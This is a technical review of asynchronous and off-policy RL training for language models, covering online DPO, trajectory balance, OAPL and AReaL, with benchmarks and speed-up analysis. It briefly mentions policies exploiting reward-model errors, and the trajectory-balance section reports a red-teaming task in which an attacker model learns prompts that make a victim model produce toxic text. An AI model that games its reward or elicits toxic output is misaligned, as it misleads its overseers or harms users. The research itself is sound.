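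There was little earlier work on this. Tang and colleagues' 2024 comparison of online and offline training included one similar experiment in its appendix, and the results implied that older data lowers performance. Another group had generated samples from a running average of the policy's weights and found this equal to or worse than using the current weights.

### The summarisation test

The task was to summarise Reddit posts from TL;DR, a public dataset. The policies were Pythia models, an open family made for research, with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Each had first been trained on human-written summaries.

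A "gold" reward model of 6.7 billion parameters replaced human judges. It relabelled a set of summary pairs, and a smaller reward model learned from those labels. The policy trained against the smaller model, and the gold model then compared the policy's final summaries with human-written ones. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the policy won. If the policy learned to exploit errors in the smaller model, its reward would rise without a matching rise in the win rate. Using a gold model also makes large sweeps practical, although it only approximates human preferences.

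The group tracked drift from the starting model using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the starting model gives to each token the trained policy writes. For whole responses, the quantity behind it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+H(\pi_\theta)$$

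H is the policy's entropy. Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy, so perplexity can understate how far a policy has moved. The study calls perplexity KL, and all the KL results below use this measure.

The group varied the age of the samples by trying values of s from 1 to 64 and generating all the batches for each interval at once. Every run trained on 131,072 samples in batches of 512, for a total of 256 updates, so a longer interval made the samples older without reducing their number. At s = 64, the model generated text only four times, and the samples had a mean lag of 31.5 updates. The learning rate η started at 3 × 10⁻⁶, so s × η reached about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, roughly twice the value at the longest interval in the later Meta experiments.

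### How the four methods coped with older samples

PPO had the best win rate when every sample was fresh, but its win rate fell as s increased. The same happened with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), a simpler policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Online DPO was much less sensitive to s. At s = 4 it reached a higher win rate at a lower KL than the other two, and at s = 64 it was the only method with a reasonable win rate. These results come from plots, so the sizes of the differences are approximate.

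Online DPO may be robust to older samples simply because it trains on two responses to every prompt. To check, the group tried Best-of-2 fine-tuning, which also generates two responses but trains the model to imitate only the one with the higher reward. Its performance fell with older samples too. Best-of-2 overfitted quickly, so the group gave it a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a third of the rate for the other methods. Its policy should therefore have changed less between refreshes, which makes the drop stronger evidence that having two responses is not enough to make a method robust.

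The Best-of-2 result rules out the second response as a sufficient explanation, and so does choosing the better of the two. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the robustness comes from the contrast in the DPO loss, which raises one response and lowers the other. Their own RLOO runs count against that explanation. The main text describes RLOO as using one response per prompt, but the appendix gives two, and leave-one-out needs at least two. With two responses, the direction in which basic RLOO moves the policy is

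$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r^+-r^-)\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}$$

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the better and the worse response. The last factor is the same as in the DPO gradient. On any given pair, then, the two methods push the policy in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. RLOO's weight is the gap in reward, which doesn't change after scoring. DPO's weight is βσ(−m), which shrinks as the policy comes to favour the better response.

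That difference matters more as the samples get older. All the pairs in an interval come from the same old policy and tend to show the same faults. After the learner has corrected a fault, RLOO keeps making full-strength updates against it on every later pair that shows it, whereas DPO's updates get smaller. Fresh samples would avoid this problem for RLOO, because a corrected fault would stop appearing in them.

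An experiment in the appendix fits this account. Other researchers had proposed a loss called Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) and argued that it makes RLOO safe with off-policy data. CoPG replaces the log-probability of a response with $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})$. But the probability under the old policy is constant during the update, so it drops out of the gradient, leaving ordinary RLOO with no off-policy correction. With this loss, performance dropped to zero at s = 16. Online DPO, which updates in the same direction on each pair, remained usable well beyond that. The two methods also apply the KL penalty differently, so the shrinking weight may not fully explain the gap, but it is a better candidate than contrast alone.

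The group's main RLOO runs used a corrected version called Proximal RLOO, which multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio for the whole response and clips that ratio as PPO does. It held up far better than CoPG, though not as well as online DPO. One likely reason for the gap with online DPO is that the clip applies to a product over many tokens. The summaries had up to 128 tokens, and with the usual ε of 0.2, a good response of that length reaches the clip once its tokens are on average only 0.14% more likely than at generation. After that, it no longer contributes to the update. Bad responses that have become more likely can still get large weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in related methods, where a few responses with extreme ratios dominate the update when samples are very old.

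### Policy size and reward-model size

The sweep over s also covered larger models. With a larger policy, the results for different values of s were closer together, so old samples did less harm. A larger reward model did not reduce this harm, but it let the policy reach a given win rate with lower KL divergence.

The two results make sense together if the harm comes from the mismatch between the old policy and the new one. A better reward model gives more accurate scores and leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit, but it doesn't make old samples any more representative of what the current policy writes. A larger policy may have less to change. Before reinforcement learning, the gold model rated the 2.8-billion-parameter model's summaries above human ones 35.2% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the 410-million-parameter model. A policy that starts closer to its goal can improve with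 smaller shifts in its output distribution, which would keep its old samples representative for longer. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

The group takes the trend as encouraging for larger models, but it comes from only three sizes of one model family, all small by current standards. Their 8-billion-parameter runs don't test whether the trend continues, because they used only a lag of one update.

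### The asynchronous system

Since fresher samples gave better results, the group chose the least stale form of asynchronous training. They adapted Cleanba, an earlier system for training game-playing agents. One set of GPUs generates responses while another trains the model, with the generator one batch ahead. After each step, the learner receives the new responses and the generator receives the new weights. Every batch except the first therefore comes from a model exactly one update behind the one being trained.

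The summarisation experiments used four A100 GPUs, one for generation and three for training. With online DPO, the asynchronous runs matched the synchronous ones in win rate and KL at all three model sizes. The 2.8-billion model trained "25% faster", which could mean a speed-up of 1.25 times, or 1.33 times if the figure refers to time saved. The group later added asynchronous training to Open Instruct, an open training library, and the library's developers used it for Tülu 3, a family of open language models.

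### When generation or training is the bottleneck

When generation and training take different amounts of time, one set of GPUs sits idle until the other finishes, and the group tried to use the idle GPUs.

If generation is slower than training, the learner can make several updates on each batch. The experiments used one, two and three. Repeated updates make the samples older. With three per batch, the learner makes three updates while the next batch is being generated, so it trains on that batch at lags of 3, 4 and 5 updates. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the extra updates raised the win rate for a given number of generated samples. But at all three model sizes, they pushed the policy further from its starting point, so a given win rate came with a higher KL.

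For the 2.8-billion model, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generation on one, so the generating GPU sat idle half the time. The group used that time to generate four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained on only the best and the worst. This roughly doubled the gap in reward between the two responses. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap between the best and worst of four is 1.8 times the gap between two, so the increase is about what chance would produce. DPO ignores the size of the gap, but a wider gap makes it less likely that the reward model ranked the pair wrongly.

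Training then went so much faster that they halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. The run reached the same gold win rate in just over half the time of the ordinary asynchronous run, and 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one, but its KL was again higher. The difference in KL narrowed with model size but was still visible at 2.8 billion parameters. Because the policy drifted further with half as many updates at half the learning rate, those two settings alone are a poor guide to how far a model moves.

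Only part of the 2.5x speedup comes from asynchrony. A synchronous run could also generate four responses per prompt and make half as many updates. Its total generation time would stay about the same, and its training time would halve. The fair comparison for the faster asynchronous run is a synchronous run that also generates four responses per prompt.

Whether the extra KL matters depends on the reward. With a reward model, a policy that has moved far from its starting point is more likely to be exploiting errors in the scores, and it may have lost other abilities. The gold win rate on summaries would show the exploitation but not the lost abilities.

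### The chatbot and the maths model

For a larger test, the group trained a general chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on No Robots, a set of 10,000 human-written responses to instructions. They then sampled three responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model, added the human one, and had GPT-4o judge all six pairs. A reward model trained on those judgements scored the responses during reinforcement learning. Both runs used eight H100 GPUs, one for generation and seven for training, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

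The maths test used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The policy was Rho-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions. It wrote four answers per problem, and each earned a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. Online DPO then trained the policy on the best and worst of the four. The runs used four L40S GPUs, one for generation and three for training.

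The table gives each speedup as the synchronous time divided by the asynchronous time. For the chatbot, quality is the win rate against human-written responses, as judged by GPT-4o, and for GSM8K it is the share of correct answers.

| Run | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time | Speed-up | Quality, synchronous and asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO, main text | 230 (no unit given) | 142 | 1.62 | 57.2% and 57.2% |
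| Chatbot, online DPO, appendix | 213 minutes | 154 minutes | 1.38 | 57.2% and 57.2% |
| Chatbot, PPO, appendix | 507 minutes | 446 minutes | 1.14 | 53.0% and 52.6% |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 1.69 | 52.2% and 52.6% |

Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the chatbot result as "38% faster" and the GSM8K result as "68% faster". The first figure is the share of time saved, and the second is the increase in speed. The two results are close when both are expressed as speedups, at 1.62x and 1.69x.

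The chatbot figure is doubtful, however. The main text gives a speed-up of 1.62, but the appendix reports different times for what appear to be the same models, with identical win rates and response lengths, and those times give a speed-up of only 1.38. The timings of single steps support the lower figure. A synchronous step took 54 seconds, with 21 for generation and 33 for training. An asynchronous step would take 33 seconds with perfect overlap, for a speed-up of 1.64, but in practice it took 39, for a speed-up of 1.38. The 1.62 is close to the ideal value, which the group says the system did not reach.

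They give two possible causes for the lost time. Python lets only one thread execute at a time, so the generation and training threads sometimes blocked each other. Generation and training also both had to stop while new weights were copied to the generator. They propose copying weights less often, which would mean training on older samples.

The step times and totals for GSM8K agree. A synchronous step took 25.5 seconds and an asynchronous one 15.1, which comes to 218 and 129 minutes over 512 updates. Generation took 12.2 seconds and training 12.8. Overlapping two stages helps most when they are equally long, and can then at most double the speed. In the chatbot run, generation took only about two thirds as long as training. This points to a simpler reason for the GSM8K speedup than the group's suggestion that reasoning tasks suit asynchronous training because they need no reward model.

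PPO's second network more than doubled the length of the whole run. Overlap saved about as much time with PPO (61 minutes) as with online DPO (59 minutes), but this was a much smaller share of the PPO run, which took more than eight hours. The caption to the PPO training curves gives the saving as 38%, which doesn't match the times in the table.

The small differences in quality are not meaningful. The chatbot win rates are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of 500 prompts and a standard error of about 2 points. The two runs' identical 57.2% win rates are partly luck, although their final reward and KL were also close. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the difference of 0.4 points is about five problems. Noise this large could hide a modest loss from asynchrony, but the results show no sign of one.

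PPO also lost almost nothing in the chatbot test, even though it had done badly with old samples in the summarisation test. At a lag of one update, the choice of loss seems to matter little for stability, but it can make a large difference to training time. On GSM8K, synchronous RLOO reached 50.0% in 385 minutes, while synchronous online DPO reached 52.2% in 218. RLOO took longer partly because it trains on all four answers. Changing the loss saved 167 minutes, nearly twice the 89 minutes saved by making the run asynchronous.

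No one labelled responses while these models trained, and the chatbot's reward model stayed fixed, so scoring was quick. On GSM8K it took 0.1 seconds per step. If people had to judge each new batch, the wait would be far longer than an update, and a system that kept training in the meantime would lag by well over one update. A fixed reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. This affects synchronous and asynchronous runs alike, so the comparison between them is still fair, but it provides no evidence about systems that retrain the reward model during training.

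### How strong the synchronous baselines were

Part of the speed-up in the summarisation runs came from the choice of library. The asynchronous system used vLLM, which is made for generation, while the synchronous system used Hugging Face's Transformers on all four GPUs. In preparation for the GSM8K runs, Transformers took about 60 seconds to generate 1,024 responses on four A100s and vLLM took 11.5 seconds on one, which made vLLM about 20 times faster per GPU. The gap between the libraries widens with model size, which could explain why the savings also grew with model size.

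In the chatbot and GSM8K experiments, both the synchronous and asynchronous runs used vLLM, but the synchronous runs left the training GPUs idle during generation and the generation GPUs idle during training. Noukhovitch and colleagues defend this setup by pointing out that OpenRLHF, a competitive open library at the time, used the same design. *RLBoost*, a later paper on using cheap cloud GPUs, notes that separating generation from training leaves GPUs underused unless the training algorithm changes too.

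Their timings allow a rough estimate of how fast a synchronous run on shared GPUs would have needed to be. The chatbot's training would have taken 29 seconds instead of 33 if it had used all eight GPUs and scaled perfectly. The measured asynchronous step took 39 seconds, so a synchronous run would have matched it if generation and switching between the two jobs took no more than 10 seconds on eight GPUs. Generation took 21 seconds on one GPU. For GSM8K, the limit is about 5 seconds on four GPUs, compared with 12 seconds on one. Both limits look achievable, so a good synchronous system might have removed most or all of the asynchronous run's advantage.

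The group answers that such systems are hard to build and maintain. They cite NeMo-Aligner, an Nvidia library that converts the training model into a form suited to fast generation and keeps both on the same GPUs. The generation engine takes up memory, so training has to recompute intermediate results that it would otherwise store. The system may also have to redistribute the weights among the GPUs before each generation phase. Nvidia's developers struggled to keep up with new versions of the generation software. They spent a month and a half adding one, and the next came out the same week. An asynchronous system can run the generation library as a separate process and update it with little work. The group concedes that the synchronous libraries of the time "likely outperform our setup".

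Sharing GPUs has since become routine. Hugging Face's training library could previously run vLLM only on separate GPUs. The company's *No GPU left behind* (2025) describes how the library added the option to run it on the training GPUs. OpenRLHF now supports both approaches, and its *Async Training & Partial Rollout* recommends shared GPUs to users who want high utilisation without asynchronous training.

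A better test of the one-update design is therefore a comparison with a synchronous run on shared GPUs. verl's *Recipe*, a July 2025 documentation page for another open training library, reports two such comparisons. Both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, with the GRPO variant DAPO, and the asynchronous runs used 4 GPUs for generation and 12 for training. With one training engine, the total time fell from 19 hours 18 minutes to 15 hours 34 minutes, a speed-up of 1.24. With a different engine, it fell from 18 hours 21 minutes to 13 hours 6 minutes, a speed-up of 1.40. The page's average step times give almost the reverse, 1.44 for the first pair and 1.23 for the second, so quoting a range of about 1.2 to 1.4 is safer than comparing the engines.

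Asynchronous training did not consistently lower accuracy. The page gives two scores based on 32 answers to each problem. When scored on the best answer, the asynchronous runs did better with both engines, at 61.7% against 59.5% and 65.7% against 60.5%. When scored on the most common answer, one asynchronous run was 7.7 points higher than its synchronous counterpart and the other was 1.8 points lower. These runs allowed responses of 8,192 or 20,480 tokens, far longer than those in the chatbot experiment, so asynchronous training can save time otherwise spent waiting for the slowest responses, even when all the GPUs are shared.

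## Training objectives that accept samples from any policy

Online DPO worked best with old samples in the summarisation test, although it wasn't designed for them. Other methods start from a loss whose best solution is the same whichever policy wrote the samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) builds an asynchronous system around such a loss and reports speed-ups of 4 times or more. Much of that gain comes from training on fewer responses or using more GPUs, and the system still needed fairly fresh samples on maths. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to train a coding model on responses more than 400 updates old.

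### The trajectory balance loss

The derivation starts from the same optimal policy as DPO's:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives an equation that holds for every possible response. With the policy in training in place of π*, the two sides no longer balance, and the trajectory balance loss is the square of the error:

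$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}}=\left(\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

The loss comes from work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and are trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. For a language model, the object is a response and each step adds a token.

DPO cancelled Z(x) by subtracting one response from another. Bartoldson and colleagues instead estimate it from G responses to the same prompt, by solving the equation for log Z(x) at each response and averaging the results:

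$$\log\hat Z(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[\frac{r_i}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\right]$$

At the optimum every response gives the same value, so the estimate is exact. Before that it is only approximate. Putting it into the loss and differentiating gives this update for each response:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad R_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

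This is a plain policy-gradient step with no importance ratio. The advantage is the penalized reward minus the group's average, $\bar R$. The step looks much like basic RLOO, which handles old samples badly, but here the penalty uses the current policy's probabilities and so changes as the policy learns. With two responses, the loss reduces to

$$\frac{\left(m-(r^+-r^-)\right)^2}{4\beta^2}$$

where m is the margin from the DPO loss. RLOO's push on the margin stays constant and DPO's fades, whereas trajectory balance stops pushing when the margin equals the difference in reward, and pushes back if the policy overshoots. A pair from an old policy therefore does little harm once the current policy has learned what it had to teach.

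### The optimum and the path to it

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The target weights are 0.5e ≈ 1.359 and 0.5, so Z ≈ 1.859 and the target probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. Since log Z ≈ 0.620, the error is 0.620 + log(0.731/0.5) − 1 = 0 for the answer with reward 1 and 0.620 + log(0.269/0.5) − 0 = 0 for the other. The average error is therefore zero whether the samples are split 50/50 or 90/10 between the two answers.

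The mix of good and bad answers in the sample still affects how quickly the policy reaches the target. If training starts from the reference model, a 50/50 sample gives an estimate of 0.5 for log Z, with an error of −0.5 on each good answer and +0.5 on each bad one. A 90/10 sample gives an estimate of 0.9, with errors of −0.1 and +0.9. Averaged over the sample, the push towards the target is 36% as strong as with the 50/50 sample. If the sampler produces only the good answer, the estimate of log Z cancels the entire error, so the loss is zero for every policy and the model learns nothing.

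For this reason, the theory requires the sampler to give every response a nonzero probability. A language model usually does, but a response with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not appear among the 98,000 that the maths run trained on. As with DPO, the theory also assumes a model flexible enough to fit every response, whereas a real network fits best where samples are plentiful.

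Fawkes and Hartford note in *f-Trajectory Balance* that, on fresh samples, the gradient of the squared loss corresponds to that of a KL divergence between the policy and its target. On other samples, the loss has the same minimum, but its gradient generally points in a different direction.

Training may also stop far from that minimum. In the maths run β fell to 0.004, so r/β is 250 for a correct answer. At the optimum, the probability of each wrong answer relative to a right one would be e²⁵⁰ times smaller than in the reference model. A run of 700 updates won't get close to that, so the quality of the final model depends on the path training takes, which in turn depends on the samples.

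### The replay buffer

The system, TBA for short, divides its GPUs between *searchers*, which generate and score responses, and a trainer, which is the learner. A shared *replay buffer* stores past rollouts so the learner can train on them more than once. Every s updates, the searchers add their new responses to the buffer and receive the latest weights. Between these exchanges, neither side waits for the other.

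The model that generates responses gets new weights at each refresh, and the responses it generates with them enter the buffer at the next refresh. If refreshes are s updates apart, even the newest responses in the buffer have a lag of s to 2s − 1 updates. The trainer draws from these newest responses with a fixed probability f, called the recency share. Otherwise it draws from the whole buffer, where a response can be almost as old as the run.

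The trainer can also favour high-scoring responses. In the summarisation runs, it was more likely to draw a response from the buffer if the response had a higher reward, while in the maths runs it drew uniformly. Selecting by reward would complicate an importance correction, because the selected responses no longer follow the distribution of the model that wrote them, but it does not change the optimum of the trajectory balance objective.

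For maths, the group used s = 2 and f = 0.95, so nearly all samples had a lag of two or three updates. For summaries, they used s = 10 and f = 0.5, so half the samples had lags of 10 to 19 updates and the rest could be much older. The loss gives one noisy signal per response, with no credit for individual tokens. To reduce the noise, the trainer used 20 responses to each prompt and only seven or eight prompts per batch.

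### Results against each baseline

| Task and baseline | Reported speed-up | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, VinePPO | Nearly 50 | Different loss; baseline time estimated |
| GSM8K, asynchronous online DPO | 1.5 | Different loss, probably different GPUs |
| Summaries, asynchronous online DPO | About 5 (3.8 for the largest model) | Different loss, fewer responses |
| Red-teaming with GPT-2, synchronous trajectory balance | 4.1 to 7 | 4 to 64 GPUs against 1 |
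| Red-teaming with Llama, synchronous trajectory balance | 6.6 | 8 GPUs against 1 |

The maths test used GSM8K and the same 1-billion-parameter Rho model as the one-update-behind experiments. TBA raised accuracy from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% over three runs, in 82 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this is 1.8 points above asynchronous online DPO, a modest gap on 1,319 test problems. The 1.5-fold speed-up is consistent with the 129 minutes that Noukhovitch and colleagues reported, but they used L40S GPUs, which have slower memory, so the hardware may explain some of the difference. The 50-fold speed-up is relative to VinePPO, a PPO variant that generates extra continuations to judge the steps of each solution. VinePPO's time is estimated from 650 steps at 380 seconds each, and the speed-up reflects VinePPO's heavy computation more than the benefit of asynchrony.

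On summaries, TBA used three of four GPUs for generation and one for training, the reverse of the DPO baseline. The runs that gave the roughly fivefold speed-up trained on 40,960 or 68,000 responses, compared with 131,072 in the earlier summarisation runs. If the loss needs fewer responses to reach the same quality, that is a real advantage, but a separate one from keeping the hardware busy. In a longer run with the 410-million-parameter model, TBA's win rate was 86%, the same as on-policy PPO's, compared with 85% for online DPO and 82% for RLOO, all at nearly the same perplexity.

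The red-teaming task is the only one where the baseline used the same loss. An attacker model learns to write prompts that make a victim model produce toxic text, and a good attacker finds many different prompts. Diversity here is the average cosine distance between prompts.

| Attacker and method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Diversity | Toxic, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, synchronous | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6 |
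| GPT-2, TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.42 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2, TBA | 16 | 2.5 | 40 | 0.45 | 96 |
| GPT-2, TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 0.49 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, synchronous | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 46 | 0.35 | 98.1 |

With four GPUs, TBA used fewer GPU-hours than the synchronous run, but its prompts were much less diverse. Adding searchers improved both measures but slowed training, and the group attributes the slowdown to inefficient communication with the buffer. The Llama run used about a fifth more GPU-hours than its baseline. Faster results can justify using more machines, but a synchronous run would also have been faster on eight GPUs than on one.

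### How much old data the system tolerated

The group varied the recency share, f, on summaries with the smallest model. The win rate was 80% at f = 0.6, 82% at 0.5 and 67% at 0.4. Although the loss has the same optimum whichever policy generates the samples, training still did much worse when more than half the data came from the whole buffer.

Maths was more sensitive. Accuracy improved with a high recency share and more frequent refreshing, but refreshing every four updates made training unstable until the group raised the final β from 0.004 to 0.005. Lower β generally gave better accuracy, but training became unstable around 0.003. A smaller β sets a more distant target and so produces larger errors, which probably makes training less tolerant of old data.

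These tests come from the first version of the paper, dated March 2025. In the NeurIPS version, Bartoldson and colleagues add experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, include Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, as a baseline, and claim that accuracy stays high even as asynchrony grows. *Breaking Off‑Policy Shift*, an unofficial summary by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, describes a simplified version of TBA that stayed stable ten steps off-policy on a maths benchmark where Dr. GRPO oscillated. Tolerating ten steps is useful in an asynchronous system, but the oldest responses in a replay buffer are much older than that.

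### Using the generating model as the reference

Ritter and colleagues call their method OAPL, for Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy. It also minimizes a squared error, but the reference is the behaviour policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, instead of the starting model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OAPL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}-\left(r_i-\hat V(x)\right)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta_1\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{\,r_i/\beta_1}$$

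If β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is the trajectory balance loss multiplied by β², with $\hat V$ standing for β log Z. The reference model wrote the samples, so Z is the expected value of $e^{r/\beta}$ over them, and estimating it doesn't require the current policy's probabilities. In the two-answer example, a 50/50 sample gives the correct Z of 1.859, but a 90/10 sample gives 2.55. OAPL therefore accepts old samples but, unlike TBA, can't mix samples from different models, and it empties the buffer at every refresh.

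The importance ratio appears in the loss only as a logarithm. If every token of a 16,000-token response has become 1% more likely, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole response is about 160. OAPL multiplies this by β₂, which the researchers set to 0.001, and subtracts the product, 0.16, from the advantage.

With β₁ set to 1, the two β values differ, and the theory no longer describes the solution exactly. If two of eight responses are correct, $\hat V$ is 0.357 and a correct response has an advantage of 0.643. To bring the error on that response to zero, the log ratio between its probabilities under the trained model and the generating model would have to reach 643. But correct responses hold about a quarter of the probability under the generating model, so together they can become at most four times as likely, which is a log ratio of 1.4. The target is therefore out of reach, and in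 practice the penalty pulls the trained model mildly towards the generating model.

For maths, the group trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. OAPL refreshed the generator every 50 updates, while the GRPO baseline used samples at most one update old and corrected for differences between the generation and training software. OAPL scored higher on three sets of 2025 competition problems (AIME, HMMT and BRUMO), whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. Each score averages the best results from three runs. The group tried four settings of β for OAPL but did not report a similar search for GRPO. OAPL also learned stably at s = 100.

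Entropy fell in the GRPO runs but not in the OAPL runs. The group attributes this difference to infrequent refreshing combined with the pull towards the generator. Infrequent refreshing alone can't be enough to prevent the fall, because entropy also fell in Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs at s = 100. The maths comparison shows that a method with lags of up to 49 can beat nearly on-policy GRPO, but it doesn't show how GRPO would have done with samples that old.

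The coding experiment used much older samples. Starting from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers generated eight responses to each problem, dropped problems with no correct response, and trained for 418 updates without generating new responses. They then used the new model to generate responses to 4,000 problems and made four training passes over them. At the stated batch size, four passes take about 500 updates, so the lag may have slightly exceeded the 400 updates claimed in the paper.

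The group compared OAPL with DeepCoder, which other developers had trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. OAPL matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench programming problems, using about 200,000 training responses against DeepCoder's roughly 650,000 (580,000 if its shorter early responses count as half). However, the group chose the best of four checkpoints using the test problems, and they couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so a small lead over the lower score they measured means little. Matching that score with a third of the responses is the stronger result, although reusing responses and dropping unsolved problems probably contributed to it.

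Ritter and colleagues describe the lag as 100 times that of earlier approaches. That comparison is fair for GRPO systems that allow a lag of a few updates, but Lanchantin and colleagues had already reached a lag of 99 with DPO on maths. Ritter and colleagues report no training times for either task, so the speed-up from such infrequent refreshing remains unmeasured.

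## AReaL and the separation of sample age from update size

Trajectory balance and OAPL handle old samples by replacing PPO's loss. AReaL, a training system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, keeps PPO but no longer uses one old policy for two different purposes. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used it to train reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and code. On the smallest model, samples up to about 19 updates old did no measurable harm, and the full runs were 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as runs with the synchronous library verl.

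### Continuous generation with a limit on lag

AReaL's rollout workers generate responses without pausing between batches. A reward service checks each finished response, by checking the answer for maths problems or running unit tests for code, and the response then enters a buffer. Trainer workers take responses from the buffer, oldest first, until they have a full batch. After each training step, a controller has the rollout workers load the new weights immediately, even in the middle of a response. The trainer workers use each response only once, whereas TBA could draw the same one repeatedly.

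In the main experiments, each batch held 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 in total. The trainer split the batch into four parts and made one update on each, so a *training step* here means four updates.

To limit the lag, the controller refuses a new request unless

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+m$$

Here N is the number of responses requested so far, including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the number of training steps completed, and m is the limit in training steps. If the trainer uses responses in the order they were requested, the left-hand side is the number of the batch that the new response will join. Suppose m = 4, B = 8,192 and the trainer has finished 10 steps. The controller can allow 15 × 8,192 = 122,880 requests in total. The trainer has already used 81,920 responses, so at most five batches can be waiting or under way.

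A response that starts right after step i and joins the last permitted batch has a lag k of 4m updates at the batch's first update and 4m + 3 at its last. A limit of m = 8 allows lags of up to 35 updates. At m = 0, the system is synchronous in the usual sense, with lags of 0 to 3.

The rule does not strictly cap every response's lag. If a response takes so long that others fill its batch, the learner uses it later than planned, and its first tokens can be older than the limit. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* describes a threshold of this kind as a control on outstanding work. *DORA* (2026), on another asynchronous system, limits the lag of each response separately, allowing the learner to be at most a fixed number of versions ahead of the version that generated the response.

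### One old policy with two jobs

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, pointed out that the old policy in PPO's importance ratio serves two separate purposes. It corrects for the source of the data, which requires it to be the behaviour policy. It also sets the centre of the clipping range, which keeps the policy from changing too fast. Any recent version of the policy can serve the second purpose, and they call the version used for it the *proximal policy*.

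In synchronous training, one policy can serve both purposes because the behaviour policy is recent. With old samples, the policy may already be past the clipping limit when the training step begins. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the rollout worker generated it, 0.30 at the start of the current step, and 0.33 now. Its advantage is positive and ε is 0.2. The ordinary ratio is 0.33/0.20 = 1.65, above the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient, even though its probability has risen by only 10% during this step. The ratio was already 1.5 at the start of the step, so the token would have contributed no gradient then either.

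Hilton and colleagues separate the two jobs with this objective, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is still the behaviour policy:

$$J_{\text{dec}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\min\Big(u_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(u_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\Big),\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

For the same token, $u_t$ is 0.33/0.30 = 1.1, which is inside the clipping range. The factor in front is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, so the token has a total weight of 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 in the update, which is the full importance ratio. Its gradient stops only when its probability passes 0.36.

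The decoupled loss can also be stricter than ordinary PPO. Suppose a token's probability was 0.30 under the policy that sampled it and 0.20 at the start of the current training step, and is now 0.25. The ordinary ratio is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, so PPO allows an update that raises the probability further, even though it has already risen 25% within the step. The decoupled ratio is 0.25/0.20, or 1.25, so the clip blocks that update.

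Fu and colleagues write that centring the clip on the behaviour policy pulls the model back towards older and worse versions of itself. A KL penalty would do this, but a clip only removes gradients, so it doesn't pull the policy towards anything.

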